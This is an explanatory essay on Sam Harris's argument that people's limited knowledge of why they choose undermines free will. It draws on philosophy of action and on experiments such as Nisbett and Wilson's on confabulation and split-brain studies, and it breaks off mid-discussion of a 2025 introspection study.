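# Free will and the unexplained origin of decisions: the argument from post-hoc justification

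## What does it mean to make a free choice for a reason?

Free will is the control that people would need over their actions to be responsible for them. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what this control consists in and whether anybody has it. Most of the dispute has been about how much room the laws of nature leave for choice. Another argument against free will starts from the limits of self-knowledge. People often cannot say why an option came to mind or why they chose it, and experiments suggest that they make up some of their reasons afterwards. The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris concludes in his short book *Free Will* (2012) that people witness their decisions but do not author them, so free will does not exist.

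Whether the argument's conclusion follows depends on what "free" and "reason" mean, and both words can mean several things, as a small example shows. Anna, alone for the evening, scrolls through a streaming service, hesitates between a thriller and a comedy, and puts on the comedy. The next morning a colleague asks why she chose it. Anna answers that it had been a long week and she wanted something light.

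### Was the choice up to her?

Most people would say that Anna's choice was up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common readings of "up to her". One is that she could have chosen otherwise, so the thriller was open to her until she pressed play. The other is that she was the source of the choice. Many philosophers think free will involves both. Others define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be.

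The responsibility at stake is a demanding kind that the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls *basic desert*. In this sense, a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame simply for having done it, whether or not blaming her would do any good. Anna wouldn't normally deserve blame for watching a comedy, but suppose she had promised her brother to save it for the weekend. He has grounds to resent her if the choice was up to her. Otherwise resentment seems unfair, though he might still have a practical reason to complain, such as getting her to keep her next promise.

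Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature already settled that Anna would put on the comedy. People often confuse determinism with fate or predictability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. If Anna were fated to watch the comedy, she would end up watching it no matter what she did, whereas in a deterministic world her scrolling and hesitating help bring about the outcome. Determinism also wouldn't make her evening predictable, since no intelligence inside the world could do the computation. Whether determinism is true remains unsettled.

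Determinism seems to threaten free will on both readings of "up to her", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out an argument for each. On the first, if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, Anna could never have chosen the thriller. On the second, if conditions sufficient for her choice existed before she was born, she is not its ultimate source.

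Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Its older defenders, including Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, held that Anna could have chosen the thriller as long as she would have chosen it if she had wanted to. This analysis fails in cases like Danielle's. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have taken the blond one if she had wanted to, but she could not have chosen it, because she could not have wanted to.

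Some later compatibilists have looked for a better account of ability, and others have denied that freedom requires alternatives at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2017) takes the first approach in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*. He points out that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also do 80, though not with the accelerator exactly where it is. We learn what something is able to do by varying the conditions a little. On this view, we would find out whether Anna could have chosen the thriller by looking at what she does on similar evenings. We would learn nothing about her abilities by rerunning the same evening atom for atom, even if we could.

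Incompatibilists reply that this is too weak. Many of them think free will requires the ability to act otherwise "holding all the physical facts fixed" (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, which implies that some choices are undetermined. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* (Timpe, 2018) gives this combination as the widely accepted definition. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve praise or blame. They used to argue from determinism. Most now hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), that an undetermined choice would be no better, because chance gives a person no more control than necessity does.

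A compatibilist would say Anna chose freely that evening if her choice came in the right way from her own wants and judgement, regardless of what physicists discover. A libertarian would typically add that she must have been able to put on the thriller instead, even with everything up to that moment exactly the same. A sceptic would grant that she made a choice, perhaps a sensible one, but deny that she had the control that could make her deserve her brother's blame. Dennett cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which just over 59% favoured compatibilism, 13% libertarianism and 12% hard determinism, the older form of scepticism.

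### What the colleague might be asking

The question "Why did you choose it?" can mean at least four things, and an answer that is correct for one meaning may be wrong for another.

The colleague may want to know the consideration Anna acted on, which philosophers call her motivating reason, or sometimes her agential reason. It is what she took to speak for putting on the comedy, in this case that the film was light. That is a supposed fact about the film rather than about Anna's mind, since she was thinking about films while scrolling, not about her own beliefs. On an influential view, acting for a reason always involves seeing something to be said for what one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adapts an example of Warren Quinn's, in which someone has a brute disposition to turn on a radio but sees nothing to be said for doing so. Such a person hardly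 seems to act for a reason. If Anna had pressed "play" in the same way, seeing nothing to be said for it, she would have watched the comedy for no reason.

The colleague may instead be asking for causes. These could include Anna's tiredness, the comedy's place at the top of the menu, or a poster she passed on the way home and forgot. Some causes are also reasons. In an example from the *Causal Determinism* entry, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one and he feels thirsty. These causes look more like good grounds for getting a beer than like alien forces pushing him about. Other causes are not reasons. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. His jealousy helps to explain the killing, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* points out that it is not the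 reason he acts on.

A colleague looking for something to watch tonight wants a justification rather than either of these. A justification is whatever really counts in favour of the film, and it may have had no influence on Anna. Similarly, a finance minister might introduce a tax on sugary drinks because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. The tax may cut child obesity, which is a good reason for it even though it isn't why she introduced it.

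A *post-hoc justification* is a reason that someone gives for a choice after making it, whether or not that reason influenced the choice. The term is not an accusation. Anna answers her colleague the next morning, so her remark about the long week is a post-hoc justification even if it is exactly right.

All four can differ in a single case. Suppose the comedy stood first in the menu and its position made the difference. Anna put it on because she thought it was light. It turned out to be a bleak film about a divorce, so its lightness could not justify the choice. By morning she remembered the good reviews, and she sincerely told her colleague that they were why she had picked it.

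The reason someone acted on is hardest to distinguish from a reason she had but did not act on. A person who hoovers early in the morning may know that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may count both facts in favour of hoovering but act on only one of them. Similarly, Anna may have known that the comedy was short as well as light. If only its lightness moved her, "because it was short" is a false explanation of her choice, even though the film was short and that was a decent reason to choose it. Cases like this are central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. If he was right, knowing one's own reason requires knowing something about causes, which is much harder than knowing what one likes.

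### Looking inward and working it out

Introspection is, roughly, direct awareness of one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists several conditions that philosophers place on it. It must produce judgements only about one's own mental states, and only about those that are current or just past. Many philosophers add that it must be direct, with no reasoning from outward evidence. Someone who sees her face in a mirror and realises she is angry has learnt about her own mind, but she has inferred it from evidence that anyone else in the room could see. On the sofa, Anna may be directly aware of wanting to laugh. If she concludes from her viewing history that she avoids thrillers on weekdays, she is making an inference that a flatmate with the same list could make just as well.

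The condition about time matters for explanations of past choices. By the next morning, Anna can no longer introspect her decision. She can introspect a present memory of having wanted something light, but to say what led to the choice, she must trust that memory, reason about what probably moved her, or do both.

Introspection may also fail to reveal causes even while they are operating. No major contemporary philosopher thinks that it reveals everything in the mind. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments did most to raise doubts about the reasons people give, denied that people have special access to the causes of their behaviour. But they accepted that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". Anna could therefore be sure, and right, that she wanted something light, but wrong to think that this was why she chose the comedy.

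If so, she may be confabulating. To confabulate is to sincerely give a false or ungrounded explanation of one's own choice. If Anna had picked the comedy because a former boyfriend was in it, and said "something light" to avoid the subject, she would be lying. A confabulator does not realise that she does not know why she made her choice.

The word "confabulation" has an older clinical use. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a character based on a real patient with memory impairments from frontal brain damage. Henry says he has been married for four months, though he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he can already have four children, he replies that they were adopted, and he believes it. People without brain damage also confabulate in everyday life, filling a gap they have not noticed with something plausible. Bortolotti prefers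 to define confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than its falsehood, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence may be right by accident.

She also shows how little the words of an answer reveal. In her example, three shoppers choose the same pair from a row of identical stockings and all say that it was the brightest. The same cases can arise with films, as when three viewers each pick the first of four films and say that it was the shortest, though all four run for ninety-five minutes. The first viewer chose it because he believed that it was the shortest. He is wrong about the film but right about his reason, so he does not confabulate. The second unknowingly chose it because of its place in the menu and gives its length as his reason, so he does confabulate. The third was also swayed by the menu, but he takes "why?" as a request to defend the choice and says what would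 generally make a film worth picking on a weeknight. His answer is a poor post-hoc justification, but it is not a false report of what moved him, because he is not trying to report that.

Bortolotti finds some fault in each answer. She thinks the confabulating shopper is the most plausible model of what happens in the experiments, but allows that the other two may sometimes occur. So when people praise a difference that does not exist, the experimenter knows they have made an error, but not yet whether it is about the goods or about themselves. Checking the goods would not settle this. If the first film really had been the shortest, the viewer swayed by its position would have been right about the running time but still would not have known why he chose it.

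### Determinism and the timing of decisions

Doubts about whether people know their reasons are separate from two more familiar challenges to free will, though the arguments are easily confused. Harris, who asks his audience to think of a film and notice how the title comes to mind, also argues from physics that if determinism is true the future is set, and that to the extent that chance plays a part, nobody can take credit for what happens. Proof that determinism is false would not tell Anna why she chose the comedy, and she might understand her reasons perfectly even if her choice were fully determined. Scepticism about free will has usually rested on incompatibilism, as the PhilPapers summary of *free will skepticism* notes, and only a very few philosophers have defended it on other grounds, such as luck or the idea that conscious thought has no effects.

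The other familiar challenge concerns when a decision starts, which is a separate question from why it goes one way. In work such as Benjamin Libet's, brain activity leading up to a movement began before people reported deciding to move. Anna's brain might likewise have begun preparing her choice before she was aware of it, and she could still be right that she chose the comedy for its lightness. Or she might have been aware of choosing before that preparation began, and still be unable to explain why lightness mattered more to her that evening than suspense.

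Neither the ability to do otherwise nor being the source of a choice clearly requires knowing why one made it. So if not knowing one's reasons counts against free will, it must do so independently of those two conditions. Dennett replies "True, but so what?" to Harris's remark that we do not know what we intend to do until the intention arises.

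## How does the argument from post-hoc justification run?

Harris's answer to Dennett's "so what?" depends on what he thinks a free choice would have to be. He gives the fullest version of his case in *Final Thoughts on Free Will*, a March 2021 episode of his podcast *Making Sense*. He builds it around an exercise that takes about ten minutes.

### Picking a film

Harris asks his listeners to think of any film in the world, good or bad, whether or not they've seen it. When a few titles have come to mind, he asks them to pick one and notice what picking it is like. He considers this as free a choice as they will ever make, because they may pick any film. He says that if they can't find free will in this choice, they won't find it anywhere.

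Harris then turns to the films that did not come to mind. Everyone listening knows that *The Wizard of Oz* is a film, but a listener who didn't think of it could not have picked it. Harris asks whether she was free to choose something that did not occur to her. The state of her brain kept her from thinking of the title, for reasons she could neither know nor control. She also could not know or control why other titles did occur to her. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, a critical essay from 2026, transcribes Harris as telling her that she can't pick them "before they pick themselves".

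The *unchosen-thoughts claim* is that the options and thoughts a choice starts from arrive without the person choosing them. It applies to much more than films. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Sam Harris*, Harris runs the same exercise with memories. Someone asked to remember anything at all might think of yesterday's breakfast, which wasn't in her mind a moment before. He says people don't think their thoughts before they think them. Put that way, much of the claim is true almost by definition, because a listener would already have to be thinking of *The Wizard of Oz* to choose it as her next thought.

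People can still direct what they think about. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* describes doing the exercise by giving instructions to memory, first to try Halloween films and then to try more films with Winona Ryder. Vinding (2025), in *Better Will*, points out that we can think systematically about a subject. We don't know beforehand what we will come up with, but if we did, there would be little point in thinking about it. Harris could reply that the idea of trying Halloween films also came to mind unbidden. Both sides seem right, since people direct their searches but each new direction begins with a thought they did not select.

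A listener who has thought of two films still has to choose one, and that choice seems more likely to be free than the films' coming to mind. Harris considers someone who chooses *Alien* over *Chinatown* and explains that *Chinatown* is boring. He has two responses to this explanation.

One problem is that the explanation may be false, and boredom may have had nothing to do with the choice. Harris alludes to experiments in which people confidently misreport what influenced them, and he infers that such stories deserve little trust. The *invented-reasons claim* is that people often invent the reasons they give for a choice after they have made it.

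The other response grants that the listener finds *Chinatown* boring and that this is what moved her. Harris then asks why finding it boring did not have the opposite effect. The question has some point, since people do sometimes put on a dull film, for instance to fall asleep to it. If she answers that she was in the mood for excitement, she has mentioned one more fact about herself, and he can ask why that mood counted for more than her tiredness. The *unexplained-force claim* is that even when a stated reason did move the agent, she cannot explain why it had that effect and not another. Such an explanation, of why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, is called a *contrastive explanation*.

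Harris's argument doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about their reasons, as an example from *Free Will* quoted in *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* shows. One morning he had coffee instead of tea. He wanted coffee more and was free to have it, and he doesn't suspect himself of making this up. But he is "in no position to know" why he wanted coffee more that day. This example would be unaffected even if every experiment on invented reasons turned out to be flawed.

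Harris needs a claim of this kind because the invented-reasons claim is only that people often invent their reasons. Presumably they sometimes get them right, so it doesn't support the conclusion that *nobody* has free will. Anyone who correctly reported why she chose *Alien* would be an exception, and the unexplained-force claim is meant to cover her too.

### The argument in steps

Harris doesn't number his premises. Written out, the argument is:

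1. The options and thoughts a choice starts from arrive without the person choosing them (the unchosen-thoughts claim).
2. People often invent afterwards the reasons they give for their choices (the invented-reasons claim).
3. Even when a stated reason did move the agent, she cannot say why it had that effect and not another (the unexplained-force claim).
4. So nobody consciously originates a decision and can account for it.
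5. A decision is one's own only if one consciously originates it and can account for it (the *authorship condition*).
6. So nobody's decisions are their own.
7. Free will requires that at least some of a person's decisions are her own.
8. So nobody has free will.

Steps 1 to 3 don't mention freedom. Someone could accept all three and still think she acts freely most days, just as she can accept that she can't say how she keeps her balance on a bicycle and still think she is the one riding it. Only the authorship condition makes people's limited knowledge of their decisions a reason to deny that the decisions are theirs.

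Step 4 also depends on more than it may seem to. A listener might consciously originate her decision by selecting from titles she did not choose, just as a diner can order from a menu she didn't write. Harris replies that the selection also just arrives. The intention to have coffee rather than tea, he writes, appears in consciousness but does not originate there. The unchosen-thoughts claim therefore has to cover the thought that ends a deliberation as well as the thoughts that begin it, which makes it much more controversial than the observation that film titles pop into people's heads.

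Another difficulty is that "account for" is ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, Anna accounts for choosing the comedy if she correctly says that she wanted something light, and the unexplained-force claim allows that she may be able to do that. Step 4 follows only if accounting for a choice also includes explaining why that wish prevailed. The authorship condition must then use the phrase in this more demanding sense too, or its meaning shifts during the argument. But the condition is less plausible in that sense than in the ordinary one.

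Vinding finds a similar ambiguity in Harris's remark that two murderers "cannot know why they are as they are". He says the remark is false in the everyday sense, because murderers can surely know something about why they are as they are. If Harris means that they cannot trace the explanation to its ultimate cause, the remark is true, but nobody can do that for anything. Vinding also complains that Harris mostly ignores slow decisions. Someone who has deliberated for months, perhaps writing down her considerations, may have a very clear sense of why she decided as she did. She would presumably still run out of answers if Harris kept asking why one consideration outweighed another. Whether that makes the decision any less hers depends on the authorship condition.

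### Why would a decision need this kind of author?

Harris says he takes the authorship condition from what people ordinarily believe about themselves. In *Free Will*, he writes that the popular conception rests on two assumptions: that each of us could have behaved differently in the past, and that we are the conscious source of most of our present thoughts and actions. The condition comes from the second assumption, and he treats it as basic. In a piece quoted in *There's no free will* (2011), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he writes that people feel they author their own thoughts and actions, and that this feeling is the only reason there seems to be a problem of free will worth discussing.

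If he is right about that, anyone who defends a kind of freedom without conscious authorship has changed the subject. In *The Marionette's Lament*, his reply to Dennett, Harris (2014) compares compatibilists to people who comfort believers in Atlantis by telling them that it is real and is in fact Sicily. Sicily exists, but it isn't what the believers cared about.

The same essay explains why Harris won't count unconscious causes as part of the person who decides. A compatibilist can say that the brain processes that brought *Alien* to mind belong to the listener as much as her conscious thoughts do. Harris replies that this describes her from the outside, but she felt free from the inside, where she cannot see, feel or control these processes. In his view, calling them "also me" does not restore the freedom she thought she had.

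Elsewhere Harris sets an even stricter standard. Nahmias (2012), in *Defining free will away*, quotes him as saying that to have free will, a person would need to be aware of all the factors that determine her thoughts and actions, and to have complete control over them. Nobody could meet this standard, because the factors include her genes and her childhood, and whatever she used to control them would be another factor she had to control. (The philosopher Galen Strawson argues from a similar regress that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do.) A review in Philosophy News adds that on Harris's view even someone who met the standard would not be free, since her choice would still be the product of her brain and upbringing. If the review is right, Harris must think free will requires more than awareness and control.

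The authorship condition is more modest than that statement, but Harris's grounds support only part of it. If most people feel that they are the conscious source of their decisions, that is some reason to think free will, as they understand it, requires conscious origination, but it is much weaker evidence that they think it requires being able to account for a decision in the demanding sense. Anna may never have supposed that she could say why lightness mattered more to her that evening than suspense, and she probably wouldn't feel she had lost anything on learning that she can't. To connect the two requirements, Harris has to assume that people don't control what they aren't aware of. Nahmias objects that Harris has defined free will so that nobody could have it, and disputes that most people understand it that way.

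### Why determinism doesn't matter here

This argument doesn't depend on Harris's argument from physics. He writes in *Free Will* that acts of will seem to arise spontaneously, and that it makes no difference whether they are "caused, uncaused, or probabilistically inclined". A listener might think of *Alien* because the past and the laws of nature determined that she would, because of a random event in her brain, or because an immaterial soul supplied the title. Her experience would be the same in each case, and she would know no more about why she thought of that film and not another.

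Compatibilists can't answer this argument just by showing that freedom could be compatible with determinism. Libertarians face the same problem, because the origin of an undetermined choice might be just as mysterious as that of a determined one.

Harris doesn't always keep the two issues separate. During the film exercise, he adds that if we could return the listener's brain to its earlier state, she would fail every time to think of *The Wizard of Oz*. He includes any random events in what is restored, so the result is unsurprising. This is the older argument that nobody could have done otherwise, and someone who rejects it can still accept everything he says about how titles come to mind.

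He also makes the stronger claim that we don't even have the experience of free will we think we have. In his words, "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion". Most people who deny free will think that the experience is vivid but misleading. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, but Harris thinks the sense of being the author of one's thoughts disappears when one really pays attention. He grants that this is difficult. Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris* (2021), a sympathetic listener's notes on the episode, connects this view with Buddhism and mindfulness. According to these notes, Harris says that there are thoughts in the mind but no thinker to be found.

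This is in tension with his case for the authorship condition, which rests on a feeling that he says most people have. He then reports that the feeling isn't there when they look for it. He could reply that people misdescribe their experience until they examine it closely, but examining it may also change it. Someone who watches her thoughts go by is no longer using them to decide anything, and her sense of authorship might fade for that reason alone. And since introspection is limited, a decision could come from her conscious thinking without her noticing that it did.

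### What Harris concedes

Harris calls people the conscious witnesses of their decisions, which suggests that they only watch their decisions happen, but elsewhere he gives people a much larger role. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he describes decisions, intentions and efforts as causal states of the brain that lead to behaviour, which has effects in the world. He concludes that choice is as important as believers in free will suppose, so he is not a fatalist.

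In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris agrees with Dennett that planning and reasoning guide what people do in innumerable ways, and that responding to reasons is part of being human. He keeps the distinction between voluntary and involuntary behaviour, and says a normal person will respond to incentives where someone with impaired self-control may not. Vinding quotes a further concession from *Free Will*. Many people think freedom means being able to do what, on reflection, they believe they should do, even against their short-term desires, and Harris agrees that people certainly have this ability, to a greater or lesser degree.

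So he can accept that a listener said "*Alien*" because she found *Chinatown* boring, and that a friend's praise might have led her to pick *Chinatown* instead. He denies that she consciously brought about the boredom or gave it the weight it had. His critics doubt that someone whose conscious planning guides her behaviour is only a witness to it. But he already accepts most of the abilities compatibilists point to when they say people have free will. Much of his disagreement with them is about whether those abilities are enough for free will without the authorship he demands.

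### Spinoza and Nietzsche

As early as 1677, Spinoza wrote in the *Ethics* that people believe themselves free simply because they are conscious of their actions and unconscious of the causes that determine them. His examples are an infant who thinks it freely wants milk, an angry child who thinks it freely wants to run away, and a drunk man who thinks he freely says things he will later wish he had kept to himself. Spinoza adds that in dreams we seem to decide to speak or to keep a secret much as we do when awake. He thinks it would be folly to say that the mind makes two sorts of decision, one illusory and one free.

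Spinoza held that everything happens by necessity, and he used people's ignorance of causes to explain why they don't notice this. Even if the infant understood exactly why it wanted milk, its desire would be just as determined. In the argument from post-hoc justification, by contrast, being unable to account for a decision is itself part of what keeps it from being one's own.

Nietzsche anticipated the unchosen-thoughts claim in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). In section 17 he objects to philosophers who treat "I think" as an immediate certainty, because "a thought comes when 'it' wishes, and not when 'I' wish". He blames grammar, which leads us to assume that thinking is an activity and that every activity needs someone to perform it, so we infer a thinker. He believes that even "one thinks" goes too far, since the "one" is an interpretation of the process and not part of it. Harris similarly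 reports finding thoughts but no thinker.

Nietzsche doesn't conclude from this that the will is unfree. In section 21 he ridicules the wish to be entirely responsible for one's actions, comparing it to pulling oneself out of a swamp by one's own hair. He also asks readers who have given up free will to give up "non-free will", which he considers a misuse of the ideas of cause and effect. He says that in real life there are only strong and weak wills.

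## Can people tell what influenced their choices?

Harris relies on experiments when he says that people invent their reasons. The most influential are reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, interviewers who said they were running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have influenced their choice, virtually everyone said no. They usually looked worried, as if they had misunderstood the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

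The psychologists found this effect by accident, after failing to sway people's choices with the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four nightgowns that really did differ.

Another of their experiments concerns words that come to mind, much as film titles do in Harris's exercise. Eighty-one students memorised a list of word pairs and then had to name, for example, a detergent. The researchers expected those who had learnt the pair "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say Tide, and they were. Across eight such cues, learning the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

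People also reported influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

Not all of these answers were clearly invented. If 10% of students give the expected word without a cue and 20% give it with one, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may well have been the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied were often only part of the cause, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they were bad at picking them, and their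 own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

If people don't observe what influences them, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people judge how plausible a cause would be, mostly using beliefs about behaviour that they share with those around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its position on a table.

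According to this theory, people will often get their reasons right. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will name the right reason, because the blow is memorable and an obvious cause of dislike, but he reaches that answer by the same method that leads the shopper to a wrong one.

The theory implies that outsiders should be able to explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic she was and how much they liked her, then reported how the facts had influenced each judgement. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts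 would influence each judgement.

Readers and observers gave very similar answers, with correlations between the two groups ranging from 0.77 to 0.99 (1 would mean that their answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated). Both groups were right about what influenced the judgements of intelligence. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. On the other judgements, the readers did no better than chance, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The observers did about as badly.

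This agreement doesn't prove that the readers had no inside knowledge, since two people can give the same answer when one knows it and the other guesses well. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object to the test partly for this kind of reason. The experiment also compared group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilt coffee made one reader like the applicant less and another like her more, and both said so correctly. Their reports would average out to no effect, and an observer who guessed that spilt coffee makes no difference would look just as accurate as they did. Averaging can't explain why the readers' average reports about liking were so far off, but it did make the experiment badly suited to finding inside knowledge. A later review, *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), cites several experiments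 from the 1980s in which people did better than observers.

### Split-brain patients

In studies of shoppers and students, experimenters have to use differences between groups to infer what influenced people's choices. With a few neurological patients, they can know that the person speaking lacked the relevant information. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture shown briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture shown to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

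Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the best-known case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, so that his left hemisphere received the claw and his right hemisphere the snow. They then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel, which goes with snow, with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

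Half of this answer was correct, but the half about the shovel was a confabulation, because the hemisphere that produced his speech had received no information about the snow. P.S. could see his hand pointing at a shovel, and he used the claw to explain it without hesitating or sounding as if he were guessing. Gazzaniga came to believe that everyone's left hemisphere contains a system that produces such explanations, and he named it the *interpreter*.

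It is hard to generalise from P.S. to everyone. Only a small number of people have had this operation and taken part in such experiments, and all of them had lived with severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains were organised. P.S. was unusual even among them, because his right hemisphere supported some language, and he could use his left hand to spell out answers to questions that only that hemisphere had received. More importantly, the surgery had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached his speech, so he was almost in the position of explaining what another person's hand had done. In healthy people, that route is intact.

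His case does establish that a fluent and sincere explanation is no evidence, by itself, that the speaker has any access to the cause. It can't tell us how often healthy people are in this position. (They can be brought to defend choices they didn't make, as experiments on choice blindness show.)

### What people are asked, and when

Three years after the stockings paper, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon offered a less pessimistic explanation of such errors in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory, where it lasts only seconds once attention moves elsewhere. In their account, errors arise when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, or asks too late, so the person has to infer an answer instead of remembering one.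 This makes asking "why did you do that?" at the end of an experiment close to the worst method. They recommended having people think aloud while they work, or asking them immediately afterwards what they remember of a particular occasion.

The two sides disagree about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum until it came within reach. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when they explained how they had got the idea. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned it. The people who left it out said the idea had come all at once, so the hint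 may have passed through their attention too quickly for them to remember it.

Nisbett and Wilson have a good reason to doubt even the participants who correctly named the useful hint. Maier gave some participants a useless hint before the useful one, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Since these participants were wrong about what had helped them, those who named the useful hint may also have been guessing.

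Thinking aloud also has limits. Ericsson and Simon accept that when someone recognises something, short-term memory holds no intermediate steps to report. The same is presumably true when a film title comes to a listener's mind. Better questions wouldn't help her say where the thought of *Alien* came from, which fits the claim that we don't choose our thoughts, but they might help her say why she then preferred that film to *Chinatown*.

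Newell and Shanks apply stricter standards to the whole field. They argue that a test of awareness should be reliable, so that embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter doesn't affect it, and sensitive, so that people get the cues they need to remember. It should also be given during the choice or straight after it, and be relevant, asking about whatever directly produced the choice.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails on relevance. A shopper might compare the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she would end up with the rightmost. She would be right to say that she chose on quality and to deny that she chose by position, since she was comparing quality all along. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It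 would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar in their 1977 paper. They thought people might be following a shopper's habit of holding off from the garments they saw early in favour of those they saw later. Their fuller report of 1978 confirmed that people had looked from left to right. So position probably mattered only because it set the order of viewing.

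This doesn't make the shoppers' answers correct. They believed that one pair was better than the others, and it wasn't. As the philosopher Louise Antony notes in a commentary on the review, they also didn't report the rule that Newell and Shanks attribute to them. Nobody asked them about it, so whether they followed it remains a guess. (Whether the hidden influence or the stated quality was their *real* reason is a further question.)

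*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings experiment, defends introspection differently. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might then be directly aware of comparing the pairs without knowing what made the last one seem best. This may well be true, but it does little to answer Harris. When Anna says that she chose the comedy because it was light, she is saying what caused her choice, not just describing the process of deciding.

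Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence but said the review understated how much there is. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worried that unwary readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* (2014), Shanks and Newell concede that many tests of awareness pick up knowledge that people may have formed after deciding. This is also a problem for those who think people can tell what influenced their choices, because even a correct report may be a reconstruction.

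Antony's own objection is that shoppers who choose between identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so they have nothing to find by introspection. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark and concluding that people are terrible at judging colours. She adds that a fair test would be hard to design, because the experimenter would have to know someone's real reason.

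### Comparing what people say with how they choose

One way round this difficulty is to infer what someone cares about from many of her choices, then compare that with what she says. Early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study, the importance 13 stockbrokers said they gave to various facts about a company correlated only 0.34 with the importance those facts had in their choices. Doctors did better when they only had to recognise their own habits. Ten months after making a series of prescribing decisions, they looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors had weighed the evidence and picked the three that seemed closest to their own practice. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

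Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how those people had chosen. In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, described in a table by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another study, people chose between real films using ratings of attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

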